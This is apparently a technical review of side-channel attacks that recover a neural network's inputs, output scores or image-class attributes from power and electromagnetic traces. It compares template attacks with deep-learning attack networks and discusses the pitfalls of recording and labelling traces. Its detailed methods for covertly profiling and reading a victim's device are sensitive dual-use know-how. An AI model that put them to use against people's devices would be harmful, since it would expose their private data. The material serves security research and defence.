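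| How often | ½, ½ | ¼, ½, ¼ |
| Mean | 0 | 0 |
| Variance before noise | 1 | ½ × 2 = 1 |
| Variance with noise | 1.01 | 1.01 |

The means and variances are identical, so the two normal templates are the same curve. Any reading is equally likely under both classes, and the attacker can only guess. More profiling traces would not help, because the estimated means and variances are already correct and the error comes from assuming a normal distribution. A tester who selected samples by SNR would discard this one before building templates, because its SNR is zero.

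The classes are nevertheless easy to tell apart. One rule is to assign a reading to A if its absolute value is between 0.5 and 1.207, and to B otherwise. The lower boundary is five standard deviations from the nearest clusters, so it causes almost no errors. The upper boundary is halfway between the clusters at 1 and 1.414, about two standard deviations from each. The rule misclassifies about 1.9 percent of readings from class A and 1.0 percent from class B, or 1.4 percent overall.

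A tester who suspected such clusters could still use templates by first squaring each reading, which moves class A close to 1 and class B close to either 0 or 2. The averages remain equal, but class B now has about five times the standard deviation of class A. Templates with a separate variance for each class would be wrong in only about 3 percent of cases, while pooled templates would still fail. It is hard to know which transformation to apply, but a deep network can learn one from the labelled traces.

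Real traces are unlikely to be this extreme. Each amplitude is a sum of contributions from many circuits, and such sums tend towards a normal distribution when the contributions are independent. Two real classes will also rarely have exactly equal averages at every sample, and many small differences can add up. How much a template loses on attributes therefore has to be measured on the device in question.

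### A comparison on neural network traces

*When Side-Channel Attacks Break the Black-Box Property of Embedded Artificial Intelligence* (Coqueret, Sentieys and colleagues, 2023) compared templates with a deep network on electromagnetic traces of neural network inference. The victim network classified handwritten digits on a microcontroller running at 216 MHz. The team tried to recover the network's ten output scores, or logits, each an 8-bit number with 256 possible values. Each trace had 31,000 samples and covered only the final step, in which the chip converts the scores into probabilities.

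For each score, they used 1.9 million profiling traces and used SNR to shorten each trace to between 774 and 8,840 samples. During profiling, they altered the victim's software so that all 256 values occurred equally often. In the attack phase, they combined traces from repeated inferences on the same input.

Templates recovered the scores with an average success rate of about 66 percent after 11 traces. Logistic regression reached about 80 percent after 10 traces. Like the templates, it computes a weighted sum of the samples for each possible value, but it learns the weights directly from the labelled traces. A neural network with three hidden layers recovered all 10 scores within 5 traces.

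The results suggest that the templates had too few traces for the number of samples. The templates reliably recovered the fifth score, for which the team kept the fewest samples (774), after eight traces. They never recovered the tenth, which had 6,299 samples, even though its highest SNR was five times that of the fifth. The paper describes estimating a covariance matrix for each of the 256 values, and dividing 1.9 million traces among them leaves about 7,400 per value. That is only slightly more than the 6,299 samples kept for the tenth score, and fewer than the 8,840 kept for the second.

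Pooling the covariance or compressing the traces further might therefore have narrowed the gap. Coqueret and colleagues acknowledge that more profiling traces, a different SNR threshold or another reduction method could improve the templates. Their labels were also exact values, so each class largely lacked the data-driven variation that occurs when the label is an attribute. The experiment is good evidence that a network can outperform a simply configured template attack on such traces, but it does not measure how the two compare on classes such as "dog" and "cat".

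### The case for templates

Templates can become much more competitive when they receive better features. *The Best of Two Worlds* (Wu, Perin and Picek, 2022) trains a deep network to convert each trace into a short list of numbers, then fits ordinary templates to those numbers. The network is trained by similarity learning, which places traces of the same class close together and traces of different classes far apart. A single pass through the training data was enough to produce powerful attacks on ciphers. Because the network does the difficult work of extracting features, the result supports the normal model as a final step but gives little support to templates fitted to raw amplitudes.

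Template attacks also have fewer settings to adjust, which *The Best of Two Worlds* calls their most significant advantage over deep learning. With a neural network, an analyst has to choose the number of layers, their sizes and the details of training. A poor result may come from a poor choice of these settings, whereas a template attack with a fixed set of features gives the same answer every time.

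Templates may also need less data. With nine components, ten classes and a pooled matrix, a tester has to estimate only 90 means and 45 covariance entries. This count excludes the weights that produce the components, and those weights are also estimated from the profiling traces and can fit their noise. Archambeau and colleagues used 5,000 profiling traces in all to attack an unprotected cipher. *A Review and Comparison of AI Enhanced Side Channel Analysis* (Panoff, Yu and colleagues, 2022) cites about 50,000 for deep networks trained from scratch, but those networks had to break a masked cipher, so the two figures are not a fair comparison.

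A template is easier to inspect than a network. A tester can plot the class averages against time, see where they separate, and look up what the chip was computing at that moment. The tester can plot the weights of a principal component in the same way. *Interpreting Emergent Features in Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis* (2025) notes that a network's success in extracting a key does not show which moment or operation to examine.

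The strongest practical argument against templates is the labour and risk of reducing the trace. Deep networks can take long traces without requiring an estimate of a huge covariance matrix. *Deep Learning Mitigates but Does Not Annihilate the Need of Aligned Traces*, by Zhou and Standaert, also describes this advantage, but many published attacks do not use it. *Exploring Feature Selection Scenarios for Deep Learning-based Side-channel Analysis*, by Perin, Wu and Picek (2022), reports that most recent studies select the attacked interval in advance, as Coqueret and colleagues did by recording only the final step. To find out whether a network is worth the effort, a tester can fit pooled templates to a few principal components of the same traces and compare the two methods on the same held-out set.

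## Choosing the attribute, recording the traces and labelling them

Templates and attack networks both learn from labelled traces, so they can only learn to tell apart classes that are labelled differently. Before recording anything, the tester has to decide which attribute to treat as the secret. The tester then has to record the traces so that nothing else differs systematically between the classes.

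### Is one attribute enough?

Liu and colleagues also support their claim that one attribute is often enough with the example of a chatbot, where an attacker may want only a few sensitive keywords from a conversation. In *Focus Session*, Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in data protection, where gender, postcode and date of birth each fit many people but together uniquely identify a large share of the population. An attribute that looks harmless alone could be similarly harmful when combined with others.

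The claim is convincing when the class itself is the secret, as with a diagnosis, but weaker for most photographs. The label "dog" does not reveal whose dog it is, where the owner took the picture or who else is in it.

The attacker also has to know in advance which attribute matters, whereas someone who recovers a whole picture can look at it and notice something unexpected. If the profiling pictures vary in another attribute, the attacker can easily add it by relabelling the same traces and training another attack network. Otherwise he has to record new traces.

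The image experiments of Liu and colleagues also favoured the attack, because the attribute was always one of the classes that the victim network had learned to separate. A network that sorts animals from vehicles may carry much less information into its later layers about whether a photo shows an indoor scene. How well the attack would recover an attribute unrelated to the victim network's task remains open.

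### What earlier attacks had to assume

Earlier attacks mostly tried to recover the input picture. *I Know What You See* describes one that exploits plain backgrounds. The victim network ran on an FPGA, and its first layer slid a kernel across the picture one position per clock cycle. Where neighbouring pixels are identical, the numbers in the multiplication circuits hardly change between cycles, so few transistors switch and the chip draws little power. The attackers estimated the power used in each cycle, counted how many cycles fell at each power level, and set a threshold where this count dropped most steeply. They treated positions whose cycles fell below the threshold as background, and the rest formed a silhouette.

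The method needs only one trace per kernel. The team tested its silhouettes of handwritten digits with a separate classifier. On average, the classifier recognised 81.6 percent of them when the victim's kernels were 3 by 3 pixels, but 64.6 percent when they were 5 by 5, because a larger kernel thickens every stroke. The attacker does not need the weights, but does need the image size, the structure of the first layer and access to the power supply, which the team assumes an insider would have.

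The same team considered a stronger attacker who can first run his own pictures on the target. He builds a table that pairs small patches of pixels with the power the target draws when it processes them with nine different kernels. To recover a new picture, he looks up its power readings in the table and fits the overlapping patches together. The team built its table from 300 pictures and tested it on 200 others. It calls the table a "power template", although the method doesn't involve fitting a normal distribution.

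*Leaky Nets* (2021) describes recovering inputs from networks on microcontrollers through simple power and timing analysis. According to Liu and colleagues, that attack relies on the program skipping multiplications by zero and on the attacker aligning the traces to the clock cycle.

Power2Picture, which Lukas Huegle and colleagues published in 2023, needs no such knowledge of individual operations. Meyers (2026), in *Methods for Security and Functional Safety in Reconfigurable AI Accelerators*, a thesis that reprints the work, describes how a generative network converts a power trace directly into a picture. During profiling, the network minimises this error:

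loss = MSE(pixels) + MSE(horizontal gradients) + MSE(vertical gradients)

MSE is the mean squared difference between the recovered picture and the original. The gradients are the changes in brightness from one pixel to the next, so the formula penalises misplaced edges as well as wrong pixel values.

The traces came from five voltage sensors that the team built into the same FPGA as the victim network. This setup matches a cloud service in which several customers share one chip. The team profiled one board and attacked another, using the standard split of its datasets into 60,000 training and 10,000 test pictures. A classifier recognised up to 96.4 percent of the recovered digits, compared with 98.7 percent of the originals. For small pictures of clothing, the best rate was 65 percent, compared with 88 percent for the originals.

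| Attack | What the attacker must know | Profiling with known inputs | What he recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with guessed pixel values | Architecture and weights | Not required | Pixel values |
| Threshold, *I Know What You See* | Image size and first-layer structure | Not required | A silhouette on a plain background |
| Look-up table, *I Know What You See* | Image size and first-layer structure | On the target itself | Approximate pixel values |
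| Power2Picture, Meyers | Image size and type of picture | On a similar device | An approximate picture |
| ScaAR, Liu and colleagues | The possible classes | On a similar device | One class label |

ScaAR assumes much less than the attacks in the first three rows, although it needs profiling and the correlation and threshold attacks do not. Its advantage over Power2Picture is smaller, and Liu and colleagues themselves describe the two threat models as the same. They object that Power2Picture needs averaging, and report that they could hardly reproduce it on pictures more complicated than digits. They attribute this to mode collapse, in which a generative network produces the same few pictures whatever its input.

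Whether the objection about averaging holds depends on what the attacker averages. Meyers describes averaging traces from sensors that record the same run, which does not require the user to submit a picture twice. He also shows an average of 100 runs, but to illustrate what a trace looks like.

Later work weakens the objection about complexity. Meyers reports a generative attack that reconstructs one-second recordings of speech from a set of 35 words. In *Leaking at the Edge*, Pankner, Gnad and colleagues reconstruct pictures from the electromagnetic emissions of the Google Coral Edge TPU, a commercial chip for running neural networks. The better argument for targeting an attribute is therefore that it is easier to recover than a picture and is sometimes all an attacker needs.

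### The attacker's position

Liu and colleagues illustrate their threat model with a phone that labels its owner's photos to make them searchable. The attacker takes a phone of a similar make, places an antenna near it and records its emissions while it labels pictures whose content he knows. He trains the attack network on these traces. Later he hides an antenna near the victim's locked phone and applies the network to the new traces. He must get close to the victim's phone at least once, but he does not touch its circuits or alter its software.

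The attacker does not need the victim network's weights or the chip's design, but the obvious profiling device is the same product running the same network. Horváth and colleagues, whose survey shares several authors with the ScaAR paper, are stricter and assume an identical device.

The laboratory conditions were easier than those in the phone scenario. The team worked on exposed circuit boards. They placed the probe beside a capacitor, which steadies the chip's power supply, and moved it around until they found a spot with a strong signal and little noise.

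A strong signal is not necessarily informative, since a clock can produce one regardless of the input image. The best place to measure can also change with the circuit. In the 2026 experiments, Liu and colleagues found that one design gave a visible signal only at a different capacitor from the one they used for most others. An attacker who cannot open the victim's device may be unable to reach the right place.

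The oscilloscope also has to start recording at the right moment. On the FPGA board, the emission was clear enough to trigger it. On the Raspberry Pi boards, Liu and colleagues used the output pins, which a program can switch to mark the start of inference. A tester can do this on their own board, but an attacker who has not altered the victim's software would have to find the start of inference in the signal.

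### Input labels and output labels

The tester chooses the profiling inputs, so he can use public image collections in which each picture is already labelled with what it shows. He does not have to read anything from the victim network to get these labels.

Liu and colleagues took their pictures from the test sets of MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photos in ten classes. Developers normally keep test pictures out of training, so they represent a user's new photo better than pictures the victim network has already learned from.

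The label can instead be the class that the victim network outputs. The tester then has to read the network's answer during profiling, which Liu and colleagues treat as an additional assumption. Joud, Moëllic and colleagues (2021), in *A Review of Confidentiality Threats Against Embedded Neural Network Models*, note that a device may return only a label or the probability of every class, and here the label is enough. The tester also doesn't need annotated pictures, because the victim network labels any picture it receives.

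Input and output labels differ only where the victim network makes a mistake. ResNet18, the most accurate network that Liu and colleagues attacked on CIFAR-10, classified 94.1 percent of pictures correctly, so the two labels agree on about 94 percent of traces. An attack network that read the output label perfectly would therefore score about 94 percent on input labels. When the victim is this accurate, a high attack score cannot show whether the traces reveal the input label or the output label.

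A less accurate victim network makes it easier to distinguish the pictures' true classes from the network's output labels. The simplest network in the study classified only 54.3 percent of CIFAR-10 pictures correctly, so the two sets of labels disagree on nearly half the traces. A poor classifier may also output some classes more often than others, in which case always guessing the most common output label would be right more than 10 percent of the time.

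### One trace per picture

Liu and colleagues recorded 10,000 traces each for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and 13,000 for ImageNet-10, a set of larger photos in ten classes. They used 90 percent of each set for training and validation and the rest for the attack. Profiling took between 2 and 30 hours, depending on the victim network and the dataset, or about 0.7 to 11 seconds per trace for 10,000 traces. An inference can take less than a thousandth of a second, so most of this time was probably spent moving and storing data.

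Liu and colleagues state that the ImageNet-10 pictures come from ImageNet's validation set, which officially has 50 pictures for each of 1,000 classes. Ten of those classes would supply only 500 pictures, fewer than the ImageNet-10 figure. The team may have merged many original classes into ten broad ones or made its own validation set. Anyone repeating the experiment would need to know which, because merged classes can differ in size, and a new validation set may include pictures the victim network was trained on.

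Each picture normally contributed one trace, without averaging or alignment. Not averaging fits the attack phase, in which a user may submit a photo only once. It also makes better use of recording time, because ten recordings of one dog would help the attack network learn the electrical noise, but one recording each of ten dogs would also help it learn what dogs have in common. Skipping alignment is less of a sacrifice because an attacker can align the traces later. Alignment raised accuracy by less than four percentage points in the 2026 experiments.

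Each label conveys very little compared with the trace it describes. One victim network in the 2026 study processed about 1,531 pictures a second, or one every 0.65 milliseconds. At 2.5 billion samples a second, one inference gives

0.00065 s × 2,500,000,000 samples/s ≈ 1.6 million samples.

Each trace has only one label, which is one of ten classes and so carries at most 3.3 bits. A set of 9,000 traces of this length would contain about 15 billion samples, but its labels would contain less than four kilobytes of information. With so little information about what to learn, the attack network can use any difference between the classes, including one that the recording procedure created.

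### How recording can create false leakage

Suppose a tester records ten classes one after another, for 12 minutes each, while the board warms up and the signal slowly weakens. If the tester then splits the traces at random into training and test sets, nearly every test trace has training traces of the same class recorded seconds before and after it. The attack network could achieve high accuracy by estimating the recording time from the signal strength, even if the emissions contained no information about the pictures.

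The drift could be too small to see in any single sample, and a network that takes the whole trace could still pick it up. If noise were independent between samples, averaging over 1.6 million of them would reduce it by a factor of almost 1,300, so a very slight change in overall strength would be detectable. The real reduction is smaller because noise in neighbouring samples is not fully independent.

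Meyers shows that temperature changes traces enough to affect a classifier. He trained a classifier to identify how an FPGA design divides a network's work among its circuits, using voltage traces from one board at room temperature, and tested it on another board at 0, 40 and 70 °C. In the worst case, its accuracy fell from 100 to 93 percent. Temperature lowered the accuracy because the training traces did not cover those temperatures. If each class were recorded at its own temperature in both the training and the test traces, the same effect would raise the accuracy and look like leakage.

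Shuffling the pictures before recording makes drift affect every class alike. Image collections often come with one folder per class, and a script that works through the folders in order records each class at a different time, so drift can be mistaken for a difference between classes. Testing on a separate session also helps, but it doesn't replace shuffling, because if the board warms up from cold each time and the classes come in the same order, the drift will match the same classes again. The tester can also record on the same schedule without running any inference, attach the labels anyway, and check that an attack network trained on these recordings does no better than chance.

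In describing their experimental setup, Liu and colleagues do not give the recording order or explain how they chose the 10 percent used for the attack. The standard MNIST and CIFAR-10 test files mix the classes, so recording in file order would do little harm. The team repeated one MNIST test after dismantling and remounting the measurement setup, and accuracy fell only slightly. In an earlier MNIST experiment, Horváth and colleagues tested on the last tenth of the file. If they recorded in file order, this is a stricter test than a random division, because every test trace was recorded after all the training traces.

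Labels are harder to shuffle when the tester has to load a different design onto the chip for each one. In the 2026 study, a network told four FPGA designs apart with 100 percent accuracy, using 1,000 traces from each. The result is plausible because the designs produce visibly different traces. But the classifier could also have used differences in recording conditions between loads, and the team's photograph of the setup indicates a different probe position for one of the four designs. Loading each design several times in random order, with a fixed probe, and holding out entire recording blocks for testing would separate the effects of the design from those of the recording conditions.

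How pictures load onto the chip can also differ by class. Compressed files of plain pictures are usually smaller than those of detailed ones and may load faster. If one class contains mostly plain pictures, its traces may start at a slightly different point or include different background activity. A trigger that reacts to emission strength can cause a similar shift if one class produces a stronger signal at the start.

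To prevent this, the tester can convert all pictures to arrays of the same size before the session, pass each one through the same code, and wait a fixed time before inference. The tester can also train an attack network on only the part of each trace before the first layer begins. If the attack network beats chance, the cause may be the loading procedure or the transfer of the picture across the chip. Leakage from the transfer is a real leak of the user's data, but it does not come from the neural network, so protecting the network would not stop it.

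Repeated pictures cause a different error. Suppose a tester records 1,000 pictures ten times each and randomly assigns 90 percent of the 10,000 traces to the training set and the rest to the test set. Almost every picture in the test set will also appear in the training set, so the attack network can score well by recognising individual pictures and may still fail on a new photo of the same class. The tester can prevent this by dividing the pictures between the sets before assigning their traces. Related pictures, such as frames from one video or scans of one patient, should all go into the same set. Liu and colleagues largely avoid the problem by recording one trace per picture.

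They also report two checks on where the information comes from. A t-test comparing CIFAR-10 traces of one class with those of the others showed a clear difference near the first convolution layer. On MNIST, Grad-CAM, a method that highlights the parts of an input that most influence a network's prediction, pointed to the same layer. This makes slow drift a less likely source, because drift would probably affect the whole trace. It is weaker evidence against a loading or trigger effect, because the first convolution comes soon after the picture arrives. The two checks used different victim networks, and the Grad-CAM result came from a single trace.

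A control with an untrained victim network rules out the widest range of other explanations for the attack's accuracy. Liu and colleagues recorded MNIST traces from a network with random weights, and the attack no longer worked. If drift, file loading or repeated pictures had produced the original accuracy, the attack should still have succeeded, provided the team recorded both sets of traces in the same way. The team concludes that the leakage comes from the network's computation and not from the transfer of the picture.

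A complete failure is nevertheless surprising, because a first layer with random weights still multiplies the picture's pixels, and in *I Know What You See* the choice of kernel made little difference to the recovered silhouettes. The untrained network may have produced a weaker signal, for example if its weights were mostly close to zero. A tester who repeats this control should also compare an all-zero picture with an ordinary one, to check whether the untrained network's emissions change with the input.

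## Training the attack network on raw traces

The attack network learns from labelled traces to estimate P(k | x), the probability of each class *k* given a whole trace **x**. Unlike a template, it does not model how the amplitudes are distributed.

### Cross-entropy

The last layer of the network computes a score zₖ for each class. The softmax function converts these scores into positive numbers that add up to 1:

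p(k | x) = exp(zₖ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

With three classes and scores of 2, 1 and 0, the probabilities are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training then minimises the cross-entropy loss, which is the average penalty over N labelled traces:

L = −(1/N) Σᵢ ln p(yᵢ | xᵢ)

Here yᵢ is the attribute label of trace *i*. The loss on a trace is 0.105 nats (the unit for natural logarithms) if the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.9, and 6.9 nats if it gives it 0.001.

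The formula contains only the label and the network's own probability for it. It has no term for an intermediate value or for the strength of the signal, so the tester does not need a leakage model. To see why it needs no normal distribution either, consider the average loss over an unlimited supply of traces:

expected loss = H(Y | X) + average of D(P ‖ p)

H(Y | X) is the uncertainty about the label that remains once the trace is known. It depends on the device and the recording, and training cannot change it. D is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far the network's probabilities *p* are from the true ones, P. It is never negative and is zero only when the two agree. The true probabilities therefore give the lowest possible loss, whatever the distribution of amplitudes. Cagli, Dumas and Prouff give this interpretation in *Convolutional Neural Networks with Data Augmentation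 against Jitter-Based Countermeasures* (2017), as well as the equivalent one that minimising the loss makes the observed labels as likely as possible.

In practice, the network may end up far from this minimum because its layers can't represent the true probabilities, training gets stuck at poor weights, or there are too few traces.

The probabilities also reflect how common each class was in profiling. If half the profiling pictures showed dogs and the victim rarely photographs dogs, the network will predict "dog" too often. The attacker can correct for this by multiplying each class's probability by the ratio of its frequency in the victim's pictures to its frequency in profiling, then rescaling the probabilities so that they add up to 1.

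### Reading the loss in bits

Suppose there are ten equally common classes. A network that has learned nothing can do no better than assign 0.1 to each, which costs −ln 0.1 = 2.303 nats per trace. If the loss on validation traces, which the tester keeps out of training, falls to 1.70, the network has gained:

(2.303 − 1.70) / ln 2 = 0.603 / 0.693 ≈ 0.87 bits per trace

The full label contains 3.32 bits. The trace may contain more than 0.87 bits of information, because any error in the network's probabilities increases the loss and so lowers this estimate. The estimate is uncertain when the validation set is small, and it is slightly too high if the tester stopped training when the validation loss was lowest.

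Networks with the same loss can have different accuracies. At a loss of 1.70, the geometric mean of the probabilities given to the correct class is about 0.18. A network that always gave the correct class 0.18 and split the rest evenly would classify every trace correctly. If a network always gives its first choice 0.4, splits the rest evenly, and is right 40 percent of the time, its loss is 1.99, about 0.45 bits better than uniform guessing. Reporting both loss and accuracy gives readers a much better idea of what the network has learned.

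### How the weights change

Training starts from random weights. The computer passes a small batch of traces through the network, calculates the loss, and works out how the loss would change if each weight changed slightly. It then moves every weight slightly in the direction that reduces the loss. One pass through all the training traces is called an epoch, and training usually takes many epochs.

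For one trace, the slope of the loss with respect to each score is simple:

∂L/∂zₖ = p(k | x) − 1 for the labelled class, and p(k | x) for every other class

If the network gives a trace labelled "dog" a probability of 0.2 for "dog", the training step raises the "dog" score and lowers the others, especially those that were wrongly high. The correction shrinks towards zero as the probability for "dog" approaches 1. Backpropagation carries these corrections back through the layers, so the label alone is enough to adjust filters that process individual samples.

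### A convolutional network, layer by layer

Convolutional attack networks, such as the one Liu and colleagues used for ScaAR, usually repeat a block of filters, activation and pooling before a final classifier.

A filter is a kernel that slides along the trace instead of across a picture. At each position *t* it computes:

u(t) = ReLU( b + w₁x(t) + w₂x(t+1) + … + wₘx(t+m−1) )

Each filter applies the same weights at every position, so it can respond to a certain spike wherever the spike occurs. This also keeps the layer small. Sixteen filters of 11 samples each have 192 weights and biases together, however long the trace is. A fully connected layer of 100 neurons, in which every neuron has its own weight for every sample, would need 160 million weights for a trace of 1.6 million samples. Filters in later layers combine the outputs of earlier ones, so they can respond to longer and more complicated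 patterns.

Max pooling shortens the filter's output by dividing it into groups and keeping the largest value in each. The example below applies a filter with weights −1, 2 and −1 to a small spike and to copies of it delayed by one and two samples, then pools each output in groups of four.

| | Original | One sample later | Two samples later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trace | 0 0 1 3 1 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 1 3 1 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 1 3 1 0 0 0 |
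| After filter and ReLU | 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 0 | 0 0 0 0 4 0 0 0 |
| After pooling | 4, 0 | 4, 0 | 0, 4 |

A delay of one sample doesn't change the pooled result. A delay of two samples changes it by moving the spike into the next group, but another pooling layer that merged the two groups would give 4 in all three cases. Four successive layers that each pool in groups of four merge 256 positions, or about ten clock cycles at 25 samples per cycle.

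Pooling preserves some information about the order of events. Cagli and colleagues recorded a chip that performed the same kind of operation twice, each time after a random delay. They trained one network to read the data in the first operation and another of the same design to read the data in the second. The networks were right on 76.8 and 82.5 percent of test traces, respectively, so they could tell the two operations apart even though the operations looked alike and their timing varied.

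The classifier usually computes each class score as a weighted sum of all the values left after the last pooling layer. It has separate weights for each remaining position, so a large shift in the trace can still cause errors. Some designs avoid this with global average pooling, which averages each filter's output over the whole trace. The average no longer depends on position, but a leak at a few moments in a very long trace barely changes it.

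### Evidence on misaligned traces

Cagli and colleagues set out to show that a convolutional network could replace manual alignment. They used a small microcontroller that ran a random number of idle instructions, from 0 to 127, before processing a secret byte. The label was the byte's Hamming weight, which has nine possible values. They trained the network on 1,000 traces, fewer than the 1,152 possible combinations of Hamming weight and delay.

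During training, the researchers also shifted each trace in time by a random amount, so the network rarely received exactly the same input twice. This technique, called data augmentation, is valid because a delay does not change the label.

| Largest random shift in training | Training accuracy | Test accuracy | Traces needed to find the key |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 27.0% | More than 1,000 |
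| 100 samples | 100% | 31.8% | 101 |
| 500 samples | 98.4% | 78.0% | 7 |

Convolution and pooling were not enough by themselves, since all three networks had the same layers. The network learned to ignore the signal's position only after training on traces with the signal at many positions. In later tests with an unsteady clock, however, the largest distortions the team tried gave worse results than moderate ones.

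Liu and colleagues tested ScaAR by shifting the test traces and filling the gap with zeros. At a shift ratio of 0.1, for example, a trace could move by up to a tenth of its length in either direction. They report that accuracy dropped noticeably but the attack kept most of its effectiveness. Pooling over short groups cannot absorb a shift that large, so the network may have relied on differences that extend over long stretches of the trace, which would be plausible for an attribute that affects many operations. The test covers a trigger that fires early or late, but not an unsteady clock or an interrupt during inference, which change the spacing between operations.

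Liu, Miteloudi and colleagues (2026) directly compare unaligned and aligned traces in *Exploring Semantic Leakage in Edge FPGA Implementations of Neural Networks*. Their victim network classified CIFAR-10 pictures on an FPGA, in a circuit generated by the open-source tool FINN. The same type of four-layer attack network identified the class in 40.07 percent of cases from raw, unaligned traces and in 43.80 percent after static alignment, compared with 10 percent for guessing. With about 1,000 test traces, each figure has a standard error of roughly 1.6 percentage points, so the size of the benefit from alignment is uncertain, but the result on unaligned traces is far above chance. An accuracy of 40 percent on ten equally common classes implies that each trace carries at least about 0.45 bits of information about the label.

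Aligning traces takes little effort compared with recording them, so a tester can easily try training both with and without alignment. If alignment helps a great deal, the training set probably has too few traces or too little augmentation for the network to learn the shifts on its own.

### Keeping the trace whole or shortening it

According to Gammell and Roy (2026), in *A Simple Transformer Pipeline for Full-Key Side-Channel Attacks on Uncropped Datasets*, researchers in much of the literature on ciphers keep only about 1 percent of each trace, after identifying by hand where the key byte should leak. This can greatly reduce the amount of data, because the relevant moment may be very short. Panoff and colleagues cite an AES implementation in which only 0.00028 percent of the encryption time relates to the target.

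Cropping is harder to justify for attributes. A tester who does not know the implementation cannot tell where in the trace "dog" should appear, and may crop out leakage from an unexpected operation. The attribute may also affect many layers, in which case cropping to one layer discards useful evidence from the others.

The main reason to shorten traces is to save memory. A convolutional layer with 16 filters that moves one sample at a time over a trace of 1.6 million samples produces about 25.6 million numbers. At four bytes each, these take about 100 megabytes per trace, or 3.3 gigabytes for a batch of 32, and they normally have to stay in memory until the gradients are computed. Liu and colleagues had traces with tens of millions of samples and name limited GPU memory as a constraint on their method.

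The simplest way to shorten a trace while still covering the whole inference is to average neighbouring samples. This reduces noise that varies independently from sample to sample, but it also blurs signal changes shorter than the averaging window. A tester can instead use a larger stride in the first convolutional layer, so that training determines how to compress the trace.

An attacker can also convert each trace into a spectrogram by dividing it into short, usually overlapping windows and calculating the strength of each frequency in each window. The result is a two-dimensional picture that an image network can process. Alhalawani and colleagues considered raw traces, spectrograms and a similar wavelet-based representation for their language-model recordings, and built their attack on spectrograms and pretrained vision networks. Their 120,750 traces contained around 1.4 trillion samples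 in total. A spectrogram that keeps only the strength of each frequency discards its exact timing within the window, so it is better suited to leaks that change the signal's mix of frequencies than to leaks that move a single sharp edge.

Keeping every sample can help only slightly. Perin and colleagues trained two types of network on downsampled traces from a public dataset of a masked AES implementation, and the better type needed 1.43 traces per key byte on average. Gammell and Roy report 1.001 with whole traces from the same dataset. The teams also differed in network design and tuning effort, so even this small gap may not come from trace length.

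### Attention over long traces

Attention gives some parts of a trace more weight than others, and the network calculates these weights afresh for each trace. Lu, Zhang and colleagues used it in *Pay Attention to Raw Traces* (2021) to attack masked ciphers without selecting any points of interest. Masking splits each secret into shares, so the network has to find two short moments in a long trace and combine them.

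Their network first compresses every one or two clock cycles into a single number. This layer uses a different set of weights at each position, which works only if the traces are aligned. For misaligned traces the team replaced it with ordinary convolution layers. Next comes a recurrent layer, which goes through the sequence step by step while keeping a memory of what came before, once forwards and once backwards. It produces a list of features hₜ at each step. Apart from a normalisation step, the attention layer then computes:

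aₜ = exp(v · hₜ) / Σₛ exp(v · hₛ), and r = Σₜ aₜhₜ

The network learns the weights **v** during training. The list **r** is an average of the features in which the informative steps count most. A softmax classifier turns **r** into probabilities.

On whole, aligned traces of 100,000 and 250,000 samples from the public ASCAD collection, the attack recovered a key byte in ten traces or fewer. On the 100,000-sample traces, the network's attention peaked, without guidance, in an interval of about 4,400 samples that contained the 700 samples hand-picked for the collection.

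Lu and colleagues also tried simpler designs on shifted raw traces. Convolution with global average pooling failed, as did attention without the recurrent layer and two published networks that had worked well on shortened traces. These failures seem to conflict with ScaAR, where four convolution layers were enough. The difference is probably due to masking, which splits the secret into two shares that are useless separately, so averaging them does not reveal it. An unprotected neural network may reveal a little about the class at many separate moments, and averaging that evidence can work well.

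Gammell and Roy cut each trace into consecutive pieces and convert each piece into a list of numbers. A standard transformer, which uses attention in every layer, takes these lists and predicts all 16 bytes of an AES intermediate value at once. The networks for ASCAD have 26 to 28 million parameters and took at most 3.34 hours to train on one GPU with less than 10 gigabytes of memory. On one byte, this design predicted the correct value from a single trace 99.97 percent of the time. GPAM, a specialised transformer that Elie Bursztein and colleagues published in 2024, had reached 95.94 percent. Gammell and Roy caution that they did not match the two for computing time or tuning, so the comparison does not show that the standard design is better.

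Liu and colleagues tried GPAM and a one-dimensional vision transformer on neural network traces, and neither beat their four-layer convolutional network. They suggest that transformers need more data than was available. This is plausible, because they had about 9,000 profiling traces for most tests, with 3.3 bits of labels each. ASCAD's larger set has 200,000 profiling traces, and a network that predicts 16 bytes gets 128 bits of labels with each, which is several hundred times more labelled information in total. Convolutional networks also have a useful assumption built in, that the same pattern can matter anywhere in the trace, which a transformer mostly has to learn. But poor settings could have produced the same result, and only training both designs on increasing numbers of traces would distinguish the explanations.

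A few thousand traces can be enough to train a convolutional network. On handwritten digits, with LeNet5 as the victim network, ScaAR reached 70 percent accuracy with 5,000 profiling traces, compared with 74.5 percent in the main experiment. A tester can plot accuracy against the number of traces. If the curve is still rising steeply, recording more traces is likely to help more than redesigning the attack network.

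Gohr, Laus and Leander (2026), in *Robust Single-Trace Full-Key Extraction from Million-Point Traces With Cross-Implementation Transfer*, recover 256-bit shares of elliptic-curve keys from single traces of about a million samples. They compress the trace heavily, then train a network to mark where a key bit seems to leak and predict its value. A separate step reads off the marked bits in order, so the network does not have to learn which position in the trace belongs to which bit of the key. The team identifies that task as the reason common designs struggle with many targets or misaligned traces. Training took minutes on one GPU, and the attack kept essentially all its accuracy when the team rotated traces by up to 61 percent of their length.

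An attribute label is a single value for the whole trace, so the network does not have to put many bits in order. The heavy compression is more relevant, because it shows that a million-sample trace does not by itself require a large network or an expensive computer.

### When training fails

An attack network overfits when it memorises its training traces instead of learning what traces of the same class have in common. Overfitting shows up as a wide gap between training and validation results, as in the experiment that Cagli and colleagues ran without random shifts. Their network had about 869,000 weights for 1,000 training traces and classified every training trace correctly after about 22 epochs. Raw traces are especially easy to memorise. When each trace has more samples than there are training traces, even a weighted sum of the samples can usually reproduce any set of labels, including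 random ones, so high training accuracy is not evidence of leakage.

Random shifts, a smaller network, more traces and dropout all reduce overfitting. Dropout sets randomly chosen features to zero during training so that the network cannot depend too heavily on any of them. Early stopping ends training once the validation loss has stopped falling and keeps the weights that gave the lowest loss.

Validation loss and accuracy can give different stopping points for training. In one experiment by Lu and colleagues, the loss began to rise after 25 epochs while accuracy kept improving. They suggest that the network became less confident overall but got more of the borderline traces right. A few very confident errors would also raise the loss despite the better accuracy, because cross-entropy penalises them heavily. The tester should choose in advance which measure will decide when to stop.

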